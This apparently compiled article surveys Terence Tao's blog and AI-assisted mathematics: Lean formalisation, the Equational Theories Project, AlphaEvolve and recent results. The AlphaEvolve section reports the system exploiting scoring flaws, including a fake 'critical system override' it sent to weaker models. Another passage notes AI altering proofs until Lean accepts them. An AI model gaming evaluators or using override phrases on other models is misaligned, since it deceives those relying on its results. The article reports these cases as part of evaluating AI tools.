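# Terence Tao's blog "What's new" and its posts on AI in mathematics

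## What the blog is and how AI came into it

*What's new* is a blog about mathematics that Terence Tao has kept since 2007. Tao, born in Adelaide in 1975, is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 2006, and his research ranges from prime numbers and fluid flow to the algorithms behind MRI scans.

Tao started the blog as a way to update his faculty page, according to the Mathematical Association of America in MAA (2009), and it had few readers until a post comparing quantum mechanics with the video game *Tomb Raider* drew 57 comments. He later posted class notes, lecture slides and open questions, and by September 2007 the site had 125,000 page views a month. UCLA's student newspaper, in Daily Bruin (2009), put the audience at more than 40,000 mathematicians and mentioned a research paper that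 came from a collaboration on the blog. The formats have changed little since. Tao posts research notes, expository pieces, course notes and announcements of jobs, workshops and prizes. Many posts have long comment threads in which he takes part. The comments sometimes contain news, such as his November 2023 announcement of his first computer-checked proof.

The "Mastodon+" page, linked from the menu at the top of the site, collects Tao's shorter posts on Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers. Many of his remarks on AI appear there first, often as rough observations made while he was trying something out. When he led a workshop on machine-assisted proofs, he posted a commentary on it as a Mastodon thread. Since October 2026 there has also been a "living summary" of his views on AI, which an AI system maintains. Tao links to it in *Math 2.0* (2026), a post that presents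 the slides of a public lecture. The summary is a convenient guide to his opinions, but the dated posts are better evidence of what he wrote and when.

### Polymath and the problem of checking

Tao's interest in proof-checking software came out of an earlier experiment with working in public. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist with a blog, proposed the Polymath Project, an exercise in "massively collaborative mathematics" in which he would post a problem on an open forum and anyone could join in. Hartnett recounts the project in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, an excerpt from his book on the history of Lean. The first problem concerned the Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that appear when one colours the cells of a grid with two colours. Dozens of mathematicians left thousands of comments, and after a few months they proved a sharper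 version of the theorem, which they published under the name "D.H.J. Polymath". Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade. Tao led some of them, and *What's new* hosted some of the discussion. TagTeam, a Harvard-hosted archive of blog feeds, lists the seventh discussion thread of Polymath15 on the blog in March 2018 and the launch of Polymath16 two weeks later.

Tao saw from the start that the method would suit problems that break into simpler pieces people can work on in parallel, and he asked for such problems in a comment on Gowers's first post. But he could not avoid the need for checking. Any newcomer might bring a useful idea or a mistake, and one mistake anywhere can invalidate a proof, so a moderator had to read every contribution carefully. As more people joined, there was more to check, but the number of people able to check it stayed small.

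Mathematicians usually avoid this difficulty by working in small groups of people who know one another. In a London lecture in July 2024, Tao called the need for everyone to trust everyone else's mathematics a "huge bottleneck" that gets worse as a collaboration grows (the mathematician Michael Harris discusses the lecture in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*). In his slides, Tao (2025) adds that the entry barriers are high and that the field requires complete rigour. A program that checks each step removes much of the need for trust. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that if one mathematician gets a step wrong in another's argument, the program reports an error, even if the two have never met.

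On a panel in November 2014, long before the software was practical, Tao predicted that mathematicians would one day work in groups of hundreds and write papers that a computer could check. Hartnett reports that the moderator and the other panellists found the idea preposterous. In 2022 Tao began organising the workshop on machine assistance, and one of his co-organisers, Kevin Buzzard, persuaded him to try the software himself. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a 2026 post on *What's new*, Tao traces the development of such collaborations from Polymath, through group efforts to formalise existing proofs, to his Equational Theories Project of 2024, in which volunteers and software settled some 22 million small questions in algebra.

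### Proofs and the programs that check them

A proof is an argument that shows a claim holds in every case. For example, two even numbers always add up to an even number. Checking a million pairs would not prove this, because infinitely many would remain. But an even number is twice a whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number.

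Logicians have a strict version of the same idea, which goes back to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it. A proof is a list of formal statements, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement must either be an axiom (a starting assumption fixed in advance) or follow from two earlier statements, some statement A and "A implies the new statement". A machine can check such a proof because nothing in the definition calls for insight or judgement.

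Working mathematicians almost never write out every step of a proof, because the result would be unbearably long. They leave out the steps that any competent reader can fill in. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and formalisation means rewriting an ordinary proof so that the program can check it. In the autumn of 2023, Tao formalised a short proof of his own, ten pages about a result called Maclaurin's inequality. He expected this to take about a week, but it took nearly a month. Hartnett writes that Tao had trouble with the trivial parts, though the hard parts went through easily. On paper, Tao could take it as obvious that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but in the software he had to cite an established result. Each time he wrote "3", he also had to specify whether he meant the whole number or the same point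 on the continuous number line.

The proof assistant he used is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's strength is partly its library, Mathlib, a shared collection of checked mathematics that any later proof can use. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Hales (2026) reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, from over 700 contributors. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that he chose Lean over its rivals mainly because of Mathlib.

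Lee writes in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) that when Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions in the code. People still have to judge whether that statement is the one its author meant. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to let a, b, c and n range over the "natural numbers". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the resulting statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

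This slip would be discovered, because nobody can prove a false statement. A misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because its proof will succeed. An expert can spot the error in two lines of code, but many statements are far longer. Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

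A paper and its code can also differ widely in practice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, and the accompanying code proves one of its corollaries. A valid Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem establishes the theorem, but the written proof may still contain an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the code passes.

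Verifying a proof is different from understanding it. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes what Lean has verified, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. This problem is closely related to what Tao likes most about Lean. In a Mastodon post, Tao praised the "decoupling" it allows, which lets a contributor prove one small piece without fully understanding how the whole proof fits together. This makes large collaborations possible, but it also means that a group can finish a proof that nobody fully understands.

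### Fluent proofs and checked proofs

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, code and proofs. It usually writes a proof in the style of a research paper, with definitions, lemmas and a confident conclusion. This style is no evidence that the steps are sound, because a model trained on thousands of papers can write a wrong step as smoothly as a right one. Tao found in his early experiments that LLMs behaved like overconfident undergraduates who could not tell their good suggestions from their bad ones.

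The models of late 2026 are much better than that, and OpenAI's release contained important new results. But a fluent proof is still not necessarily a checked one. Three of the 722 papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. A proof assistant catches sign errors that a tired referee can miss, whether a person or an AI made them.

The two technologies also work together. An LLM can write its proof in Lean, or translate an existing one, and use the error messages to try again. Hales calls this autoformalisation and says that it became a practical reality in 2026. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Somebody still has to run the check. When Buzzard tried, his own machine ran out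 of memory, and he finished on a 96-core computer that Anthropic lent him.

People who build AI systems also follow what a mathematician writes because a proof is right or wrong, and a machine can often settle which. In most fields, human judges have to decide whether an answer is good, and they disagree. Mathematics can therefore test reasoning without giving credit for a fluent but wrong answer, and it has a supply of unsolved problems whose answers cannot have been in the training data. AI companies use it as such a test. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to the companies' push to solve mathematical problems "as a benchmark".

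A proof assistant can check a proof immediately, but it can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving. The introduction to an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* page mentions the common view that AI will advance fastest in areas of science where it can verify results quickly. It contrasts this with the history of astronomy, where a correct idea could wait decades or longer for confirmation.

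This audience takes Tao's reports seriously because he can judge the mathematics and has no model to sell. But he has collaborated with the AI industry, and in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, where he introduced Green (2026), he wrote that these collaborations had made him ineligible to sign the letter, which he supported. Some AI researchers have thought him too cautious. Harris quotes Christian Szegedy, then at Elon Musk's xAI, who had talked with Tao at length and thought he was out of touch with what was coming.

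### How the content changed

For most of its life the blog had little to do with AI. The archived feed for early 2018 shows Polymath threads among lecture notes on complex analysis, and TagTeam's listing for early 2021 has course notes, research notes and a job advertisement. The monthly counts on ooh.directory's *What's new* page total 32 posts between October 2022 and December 2023, or about two a month. In late 2024 the TagTeam listing includes a notice about a fund for AI in mathematics, between posts on irrational numbers and random matrices.

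By 2026 the mix of posts had changed. TagTeam lists 24 posts from 15 January to 6 August, nine of them in July. Going by their titles, they divide roughly as follows.

| Kind of post | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research notes | 5 | Rogers' theorem on sieving (19 January); Gilbreath's conjecture (11 July) |
| Challenges and shared projects | 5 | Repository of optimisation constants (22 January); distillation challenge (13 March) |
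| Small programs and visualisations | 5 | "Old and new apps via modern coding agents" (11 July) |
| "Digestions" of recent results | 3 | Unit distances (3 July); Jacobian conjecture (21 July); HRT conjecture (6 August) |
| Institute notices | 3 | Search for a deputy director (27 February) |
| Other | 3 | Essay on human thought in the age of AI (29 March); federal grant rules (9 June) |

Tao uses "digestion" to mean turning a correct proof into one that people understand, accept and can build on. The sorting is crude, since it isn't always clear from a title whether AI was used in the work, and some of the research notes may belong with the AI-assisted posts. Even so, a regular reader from 2021 would have recognised perhaps half of the list.

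The blog changed more sharply in September. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and three days later Tao posted the medallists' declaration. Between 12 September and 2 November the blog carried at least sixteen guest posts. Most are essays, from a philosophical piece by De Toffoli and Duede (2026), *After Math*, on 12 September to one by Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, on 2 November. Some are announcements or statements by organisations, including one from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) on 21 September. Hales contributed a guide to Lean on 9 October, and on 24 October Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) posted *oai-math-revised*, a call for volunteers to rewrite OpenAI's papers.

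Tao's own posts from these weeks are fewer and mostly short, such as the lecture slides of 10 October and *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a 31 October notice of a British report. His guests' posts are easy to mistake for his, because the line under each title lists Terence Tao as the author even when he has only uploaded the text. At the top of a guest post, Tao names the real author in an italic note signed "T." and usually mentions that he used AI to convert the file.

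## Collaborative projects checked by computer

### The Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

In November 2023 Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Katalin Marton had posed. Tao then invited anyone interested to help formalise the proof in Lean.

The theorem is about strings of n binary digits, added digit by digit without carrying, so that 011 + 110 = 101. Take a set A of such strings and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members. If A has N members and no particular structure, there are roughly N²/2 different sums. If A is a subspace, meaning that it contains the sum of any two of its members, then A + A is no bigger than A. The theorem shows that any set with few sums is close to a subspace. The project's repository, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, gives the exact statement: if A + A is at most K times as large as A,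 then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A. "Polynomial" in the name refers to the power of K in this bound.

Tao began by writing a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits a proof into small linked statements that different people can formalise. He took most of the text from the original paper. The blueprint software, by Patrick Massot and others, links each statement to its Lean code and draws a coloured graph showing how the statements depend on each other and which still lack a proof. A volunteer can pick one lemma and prove it, assuming the lemmas it depends on. Tao (2023) wrote on Mastodon on 27 November that the blueprint had turned out to matter as much as the formalising, and that a longer project would need a sizeable group of people to write one.

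About thirty people took part, including computer scientists and people who simply enjoyed puzzles, according to Plus' *proof assistants part 2*. The paper suited them because it was only 33 pages long and relied little on other results. They finished in about three weeks. Much of their effort in the first few days went into agreeing how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof uses throughout. The last thing they proved was that the sets {1}, {2} and {3, 4} have no members in common, according to Tao's slides. They then formalised several consequences of the theorem and an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao that lowers the exponent from 12, according to the project's page.

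Lean did the checking, but Tao still had to run the project by hand. He posted lists of open tasks in a chat forum and recorded which volunteers had claimed them. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), the final paper of his next collaboration, describes this work as time-consuming and explains how the collaborators automated much of it.

### Twenty-two million questions

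The Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers had checked a theorem already proved on paper. On 25 September 2024 Tao proposed on the blog to use the same tools on questions that were mostly still open. The idea came from a July 2023 question about two algebraic laws on the website MathOverflow. Tao had suggested on social media that a graduate student might map the relations between many such laws, but nobody volunteered. A year later he chose this as a pilot project because it would split into loosely connected pieces, need little advanced mathematics and have a numerical measure of progress.

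A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two of its elements into a third, with no further rules assumed. A law is an equation that must hold for every choice of elements. The commutative law is x◇y = y◇x, and the associative law is x◇(y◇z) = (x◇y)◇z. Apart from trivial variants, there are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Tao (2024) told participants at the launch that he was leaving out combinations of several laws to keep the pilot simple.

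To show that one law implies another, one derives the second from the first. Suppose that x◇y = z◇w for all x, y, z and w, so that every product has the same value. Setting z = y and w = x gives x◇y = y◇x, the commutative law. To show that one law does not imply another, one needs only a single magma that satisfies the first but not the second. For example, the operation x◇y = 1 − xy on the set {0, 1} is commutative because xy = yx. But (0◇0)◇1 = 1◇1 = 0, while 0◇(0◇1) = 0◇1 = 1, so the commutative law does not imply the associative law.

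These examples take a minute each, but logicians have proved that no algorithm can settle every question of this type. Some implications fail only in infinite magmas.

### How the participants answered them

Most of the answers followed from other answers. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B cannot imply C. Reversing the order of every product also turns one correct answer into another. With these rules, 10,657 proofs of implications and 586,925 refutations were enough to determine the rest.

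Many of the true implications are easy to prove. If a law has x alone on one side and no x on the other, as in x = y◇z, then all the elements must be equal, because the right-hand side stays the same when x changes. A magma with one element obeys every law, so such a law implies all the others. In total, 1,496 laws are equivalent to x = y, though some need a much longer argument. The participants proved about 15,000 implications by mechanically substituting one law into another, and about four million more followed from these.

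For the false implications they went through every multiplication table with two, three or four elements, about 4.3 billion in all, which took 165 hours of processor time. One magma can answer a great many questions, because no law that it obeys can imply a law that it breaks. A magma that obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694 refutes nearly 3.7 million implications. In the end 524 small magmas refuted 13,632,566 implications, or about 98% of the false ones. (The paper prints 96.3%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

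With five elements there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables, too many to search, so the participants turned to special families. In one family, x◇y is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a prime number. Take Law 1286, which is x = y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y), and let x◇y = x + 7y, with remainders on division by 11. The right-hand side comes to 56x + 99y, which leaves x, so the law holds. But x◇x = 8x, so this magma does not satisfy the law x = x◇x.

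The participants also relied heavily on automated theorem provers, an older kind of AI that uses fixed rules of logic and no training data. A prover starts from the given law and the negation of the law to be proved, and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Two provers, Vampire and Prover9, can each prove every true implication on the list. But a prover may have bugs, and its user may enter the wrong problem. Bolan and colleagues report misplacing quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists") in their input, which gave them false proofs of a statement that is still open. They therefore accepted a prover's result only after a script had rewritten it as a Lean proof.

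The infinite cases needed new ideas. Participants named the laws x = y◇(x◇(y◇x)) and x = (y◇x)◇(y◇(y◇x)) after the cartoon characters Asterix and Obelix, respectively. In a finite magma, the Asterix law implies the Obelix law. The Asterix law makes every element x equal to y◇(something), so multiplying by y on the left reaches every element. Because the magma is finite, this multiplication never sends two different elements to the same place, so y can be cancelled. Substituting y◇x for x in the Asterix law gives y◇x = y◇((y◇x)◇(y◇(y◇x))), and cancelling the first y on each side leaves the Obelix law. In an infinite magma the cancellation can fail, and the participants showed that the implication can fail too.

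They did so with a "greedy" construction, which starts with a table that is blank except for a few entries that break the second law. They then fill the blanks one at a time, usually with a new element, and add whatever entries the first law requires. These entries can conflict. Under the law x = y◇(y◇(x◇y)), for instance, if x◇y and z◇y both equal w for different x and z, then y◇(y◇w) has to equal both x and z. So they add a rule that x◇y and z◇y are never equal when x and z differ, check that they can always fill the next blank without breaking the rules, and repeat the process forever. Participants automated this method and used it to settle hundreds of other questions.

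| Method | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Substituting one law into another | About 15,000 implications directly, and about 4 million more as consequences |
| Automated theorem provers | Enough implications to yield all 8,178,279 true ones (37.12% of the total) |
| All magmas with up to four elements | 13,632,566 of the 13,855,357 false implications |
| Greedy constructions | Hundreds of false implications with no easy counterexample |
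| Constructions for individual cases | About two dozen of the hardest false implications |

The methods overlap, so the rows don't add up to the total. According to Tao's slides, about a thousand questions were left after the easy methods.

More than fifty people contributed. A volunteer claimed a task on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a script stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. When the volunteer submitted a proof, the system automatically ran Lean on it, and other programs looked for unauthorised axioms and rechecked the proof independently. A maintainer then reviewed the code. Lean checked only the 600,000 or so proofs and refutations that generate the other results, because checking all 22 million separately would have taken far too long. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the remaining 97% using the simple rules above.

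### An error in a hard case

By 10 November 2024, only two questions remained, apart from mirror images. One was whether law 1516, x = (y◇y)◇(x◇(x◇y)), implies law 255, x = ((x◇x)◇x)◇x. Tao (2024) reported in *713, 1289, 1447*, a chat thread named after three of the laws, that he might already have an answer to this question and was writing it up.

Tao answered that law 1516 does not imply law 255. He started from a magma that obeys both laws and added infinitely many new elements. He arranged that x◇x = a and a◇x = a for some new element x and old element a. Then ((x◇x)◇x)◇x = (a◇x)◇x = a◇x = a, which is different from x, so law 255 fails. The hard part was filling in the rest of the operation table so that law 1516 still held.

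Marco Petracci formalised this proof with Lorenzo Luccioli and Pietro Monticone, and his master's thesis at the University of Bologna describes what went wrong (Petracci, in *Collaboration and Innovation in the Equational Theories Project*). The final construction follows seven rules. Tao's first version lacked three of them and had a weaker form of a fourth, and some of its obscure passages turned out to be incorrect. The argument needs the equation b◇z = y to have infinitely many solutions z for each old element b and new element y, but each step of the construction can add only finitely many entries. One gap in the first version was its ambiguity about how these finite steps produce infinitely many solutions.

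The three formalisers tried to work around this without changing the structure of their code. They had almost finished when a deeper problem forced them to change the argument, and Tao rewrote the blueprint. Each step now has to provide at least m solutions, where m grows without limit as the construction goes on. Petracci thinks people could have found some of the mistakes without Lean but might have missed a few subtle ones. This is an insider's account of a single proof, but the final paper says more generally that checking greedy constructions by hand was "highly error-prone" and that Lean and the automated provers often exposed serious gaps.

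The other remaining question, whether law 1729 implies law 817, took several months to settle and formalise. The answer is no, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. According to a summary of Tao's December 2025 post on *The Equational Theories Project*, settling the project's questions took two months and formalising the answers took five more. People still did much of the formalising by hand, and the last proofs were in Lean by 14 April 2025.

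### The small part that LLMs played

LLMs did not write many of the project's proofs, although some participants had hoped early on that they would. They helped to write the code for the project's visualisation tools and completed lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. Bolan and colleagues found that, on the hard questions, LLMs suggested nothing useful that the human participants could not propose themselves.

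The small role of LLMs in the project is evidence about the public models of late 2024, and was partly due to cost. *Employing the newest AI tools* (Brox, 2025) quotes Tao's explanation that LLMs could resolve many of the implications, but that older provers were far cheaper and already handled nearly all of the same ones. Tao expected newer models to matter more in similar projects, and Brox, one of the participants, wondered whether to redo the project with them.

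A much simpler kind of machine learning later did surprisingly well. Participants trained a small neural network on 1% of the answers, and it predicted the others with 99.3% accuracy. With 0.1%, it still reached 92.2%. Always answering "false" would be right 63% of the time. The network produces no proofs, so it could not have replaced the provers, but its success suggests that most of the questions follow regular patterns.

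### How far the design carries over

The project is good evidence that people can build on mathematics from strangers and unreliable programs without having to trust either. A wrong proof failed to compile whether it came from a professor, an amateur or an automated prover, which removed the bottleneck that had limited Polymath.

People still had to organise the work and check that the definitions were right. Bolan and colleagues compare the maintainers to the senior scientists who run a large experiment, and they regret not appointing a team of maintainers before the launch. Participants developed a theory of "free magmas" before they realised that Mathlib already had one. The project also had an organiser whose reputation is enough to attract volunteers.

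The evidence is much weaker for mathematics in general. In his slides, Tao describes the problem as one chosen to be "maximally favorable" to collaboration. All the questions had the same form, most were easy, and partial success was always useful. A typical research problem has a few very hard steps, and a partial proof is often useless. Even stating the pieces in Lean can be difficult. Tao gives the example of a project in analysis that needs thousands of rough estimates of size, which Lean supported poorly at the time.

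In the first week, participant Yakov Pechersky raised a different doubt in a discussion with Vlad Tsyrklevich. He wrote that brute force could undoubtedly solve the problem, but questioned whether it would generate any mathematical insight (Tsyrklevich and Pechersky, 2024). He thought the point was to learn how people contribute. The project did produce some new algebra, including "magma cohomology", a way of building larger magmas out of smaller ones. But according to the final paper, the participants may have missed some interesting human proofs by using the provers early. For example, they developed a substantial theory of law 854, which finite counterexamples later made unnecessary for the project. Nobody would have found the theory if those counterexamples had come first.

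### The Distillation Challenge

In March 2026 Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched the Mathematics Distillation Challenge, a competition to see how much of the project's knowledge would fit on one page. It reuses the 22 million answers and is hosted by the SAIR Foundation, of which Tao is a board member. Contestants write a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes. An inexpensive LLM receives the sheet along with true-or-false questions about whether one law implies another.

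The announcement on What's new gives a sample question: if x◇(y◇z) = (z◇w)◇w always holds, does x◇(y◇x) = (x◇y)◇z always hold as well? It does not. One counterexample is the operation on {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} in which every product is 0 except 1◇2 = 3 and 3◇4 = 1. Both sides of the first law are then always 0, so that law holds. The second law fails when x = 1, y = 2 and z = 4, because 1◇(2◇1) = 0 but (1◇2)◇4 = 3◇4 = 1.

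Without help, the cheap models got about 50% of such questions right, no better than chance. Early cheat sheets raised this to between 55% and 60%. These modest scores are the only ones in the announcement. A sheet that said "always answer false" would score 63% on the full set of answers, so the percentages mean little without knowing the mix of true and false questions in the test.

Contestants could practise on 1,200 public problems, 1,000 selected at random and 200 hard ones on which the obvious strategies fail. Submissions closed on 20 April, and the organisers planned to test them on private questions and admit the best 1,000 to a second stage. Tao hoped the winning sheets would contain techniques that people could read and use on other problems. A high score alone would not show that they did, since a sheet might help a model through shortcuts that predict the answer without explaining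 it, much as the neural network did.

The second stage makes such shortcuts less useful, because contestants must supply a proof or a counterexample with each answer. SAIR's judging software, *stage2-judge*, uses Lean to check them. The stage has produced at least one solver, since *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on equational reasoning with checkable proofs, cites a Stage 2 entry.

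## Reports and tests of AI on mathematical problems

### AlphaEvolve

In January 2025, while volunteers were still formalising the last answers of the Equational Theories Project, Tao began testing an AI system called AlphaEvolve. He worked with Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner. They gave the system a new problem every day or two for a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

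AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects that score well on some numerical measure, such as a tight packing of shapes. A traditional search program starts with one candidate, makes a small change, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. AlphaEvolve does this to computer programs instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs each program and scores the result. An LLM writes variations on the better programs, the evaluator scores those, and the best go into the next round. In the mode the researchers used most, each program is itself a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the LLM can lead to millions of trials that each take little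 computation. A nonsensical suggestion does little harm, because it scores badly and is discarded.

The researchers tried 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Unusually for this field, the researchers also reported the failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly. The 23 improvements out of 67 are not a success rate for mathematics in general, because the researchers mostly picked problems that they could restate as a search for a high score, and for some the best known result was already the best possible. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to any famous conjecture, and it did poorly on problems about the distribution of prime numbers. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each, often in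 fields they did not know well.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In *Math discovery at scale*, his November 2025 post about the study, Tao describes a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The evaluator accepted distances that agreed to many decimal places, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same spot. In a logic puzzle where it had to question weaker LLMs, it got a perfect score by announcing a fake "critical system override" that ordered them to tell the truth. Another problem was to find the largest sofa that fits round a right-angled corner in a corridor. The researchers counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout, so that it could not pass through the walls between the moments that the evaluator checked. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the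 best known sofa and found new ones for a three-dimensional version.

The study's most detailed case concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction in a space whose coordinates are remainders on division by a prime p. The aim is to find small ones. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4. This matches the two main terms of the earlier record and improves only the lower-order part. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote an informal proof, and a third, AlphaProof, formalized it in Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. They had thought this construction was a more noticeable advance until they found nearly the same one in a paper by Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao. Tao does not know whether AlphaEvolve had absorbed that paper in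 training.

On the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was worse than choosing points at random, but it gave Tao the idea of combining the two methods. The combination beat both, and he proved the result himself. Human hints also helped a lot. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre two-dimensional Nikodym sets until the researchers told it how small a set was possible. It then found better ones immediately and eventually reached that size.

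### An Erdős problem in stages

In *The story of Erdős problem #1026* (December 2025), Tao describes how people and several AI systems solved a problem from the Erdős problems website. Erdős posed it in 1975 in terms that Tao calls "rather ambiguous", so the participants first had to decide what it meant.

In their version, one writes down n different positive numbers that add up to 1, then crosses some out so that the rest steadily rise or fall. The question is how large a sum one can always keep. With three numbers the answer is 2/3, because any two numbers either rise or fall, and the two largest add up to at least 2/3. With four numbers it is 1/2. If all four are close to 1/4 and their ranks by size are 2, 1, 4, 3 in the order written, one can keep only two of them.

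According to daily.dev's summary, *The story of Erdős problem #1026*, people worked out small cases, and then Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, wrote a Lean proof without human help. The proof covered the case where n is a square number k², for which the answer is 1/k.

A simpler "blow-up" argument followed, based on a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres that any N different numbers contain a rising or falling subsequence of at least √N terms. The argument replaces each number xᵢ with a block of mᵢ² numbers very close to it, where mᵢ is roughly proportional to xᵢ. Each block is arranged so that it contains no rising or falling subsequence longer than mᵢ. By the theorem, the whole list has a rising or falling subsequence of at least √(m₁² + … + mₙ²) terms, which is at least (m₁ + … + mₙ)/√n. This subsequence uses at most mᵢ terms from each block, so the original numbers whose blocks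 it uses add up to at least 1/√n of the total.

For other values of n, AlphaEvolve searched for the least favourable lists, and its results suggested an exact formula: if n = k² + 2a + 1, with a between −k and k, one can always keep k/(k² + a). AI-assisted literature searches then connected the problem to recent work on packing squares, which supplied the missing part of the proof. AI helped at several stages, but the solution also depended on people and on a theorem that had already been published.

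### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's LLM Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from Alpöge's post.

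The conjecture is about maps that turn n complex numbers into n others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so one can undo it locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map with polynomial formulas, so no two points could land in the same place.

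The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the first coordinate of its image is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The determinant takes longer to work out, but Ramos and colleagues verified the example in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The example disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case remains open.

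The formula does not show where it came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on 21 July, Tao notes that the determinant could have contained terms up to degree 18, all of which must cancel except the constant. (He counts 1,299 cancelling equations, but his formula for the count yields 1,329.) Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry as he could.

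He multiplies a linear polynomial, L = as + bt, by a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, so one cannot undo the multiplication globally.

The map also has to be invertible locally. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao excludes such rescalings by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1. The left-hand side, the resultant, is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, so setting it to 1 keeps the root of L separate from the roots of Q. A small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and one can still tell which root belongs to L. Two different pairs that are close together therefore never have the same product.

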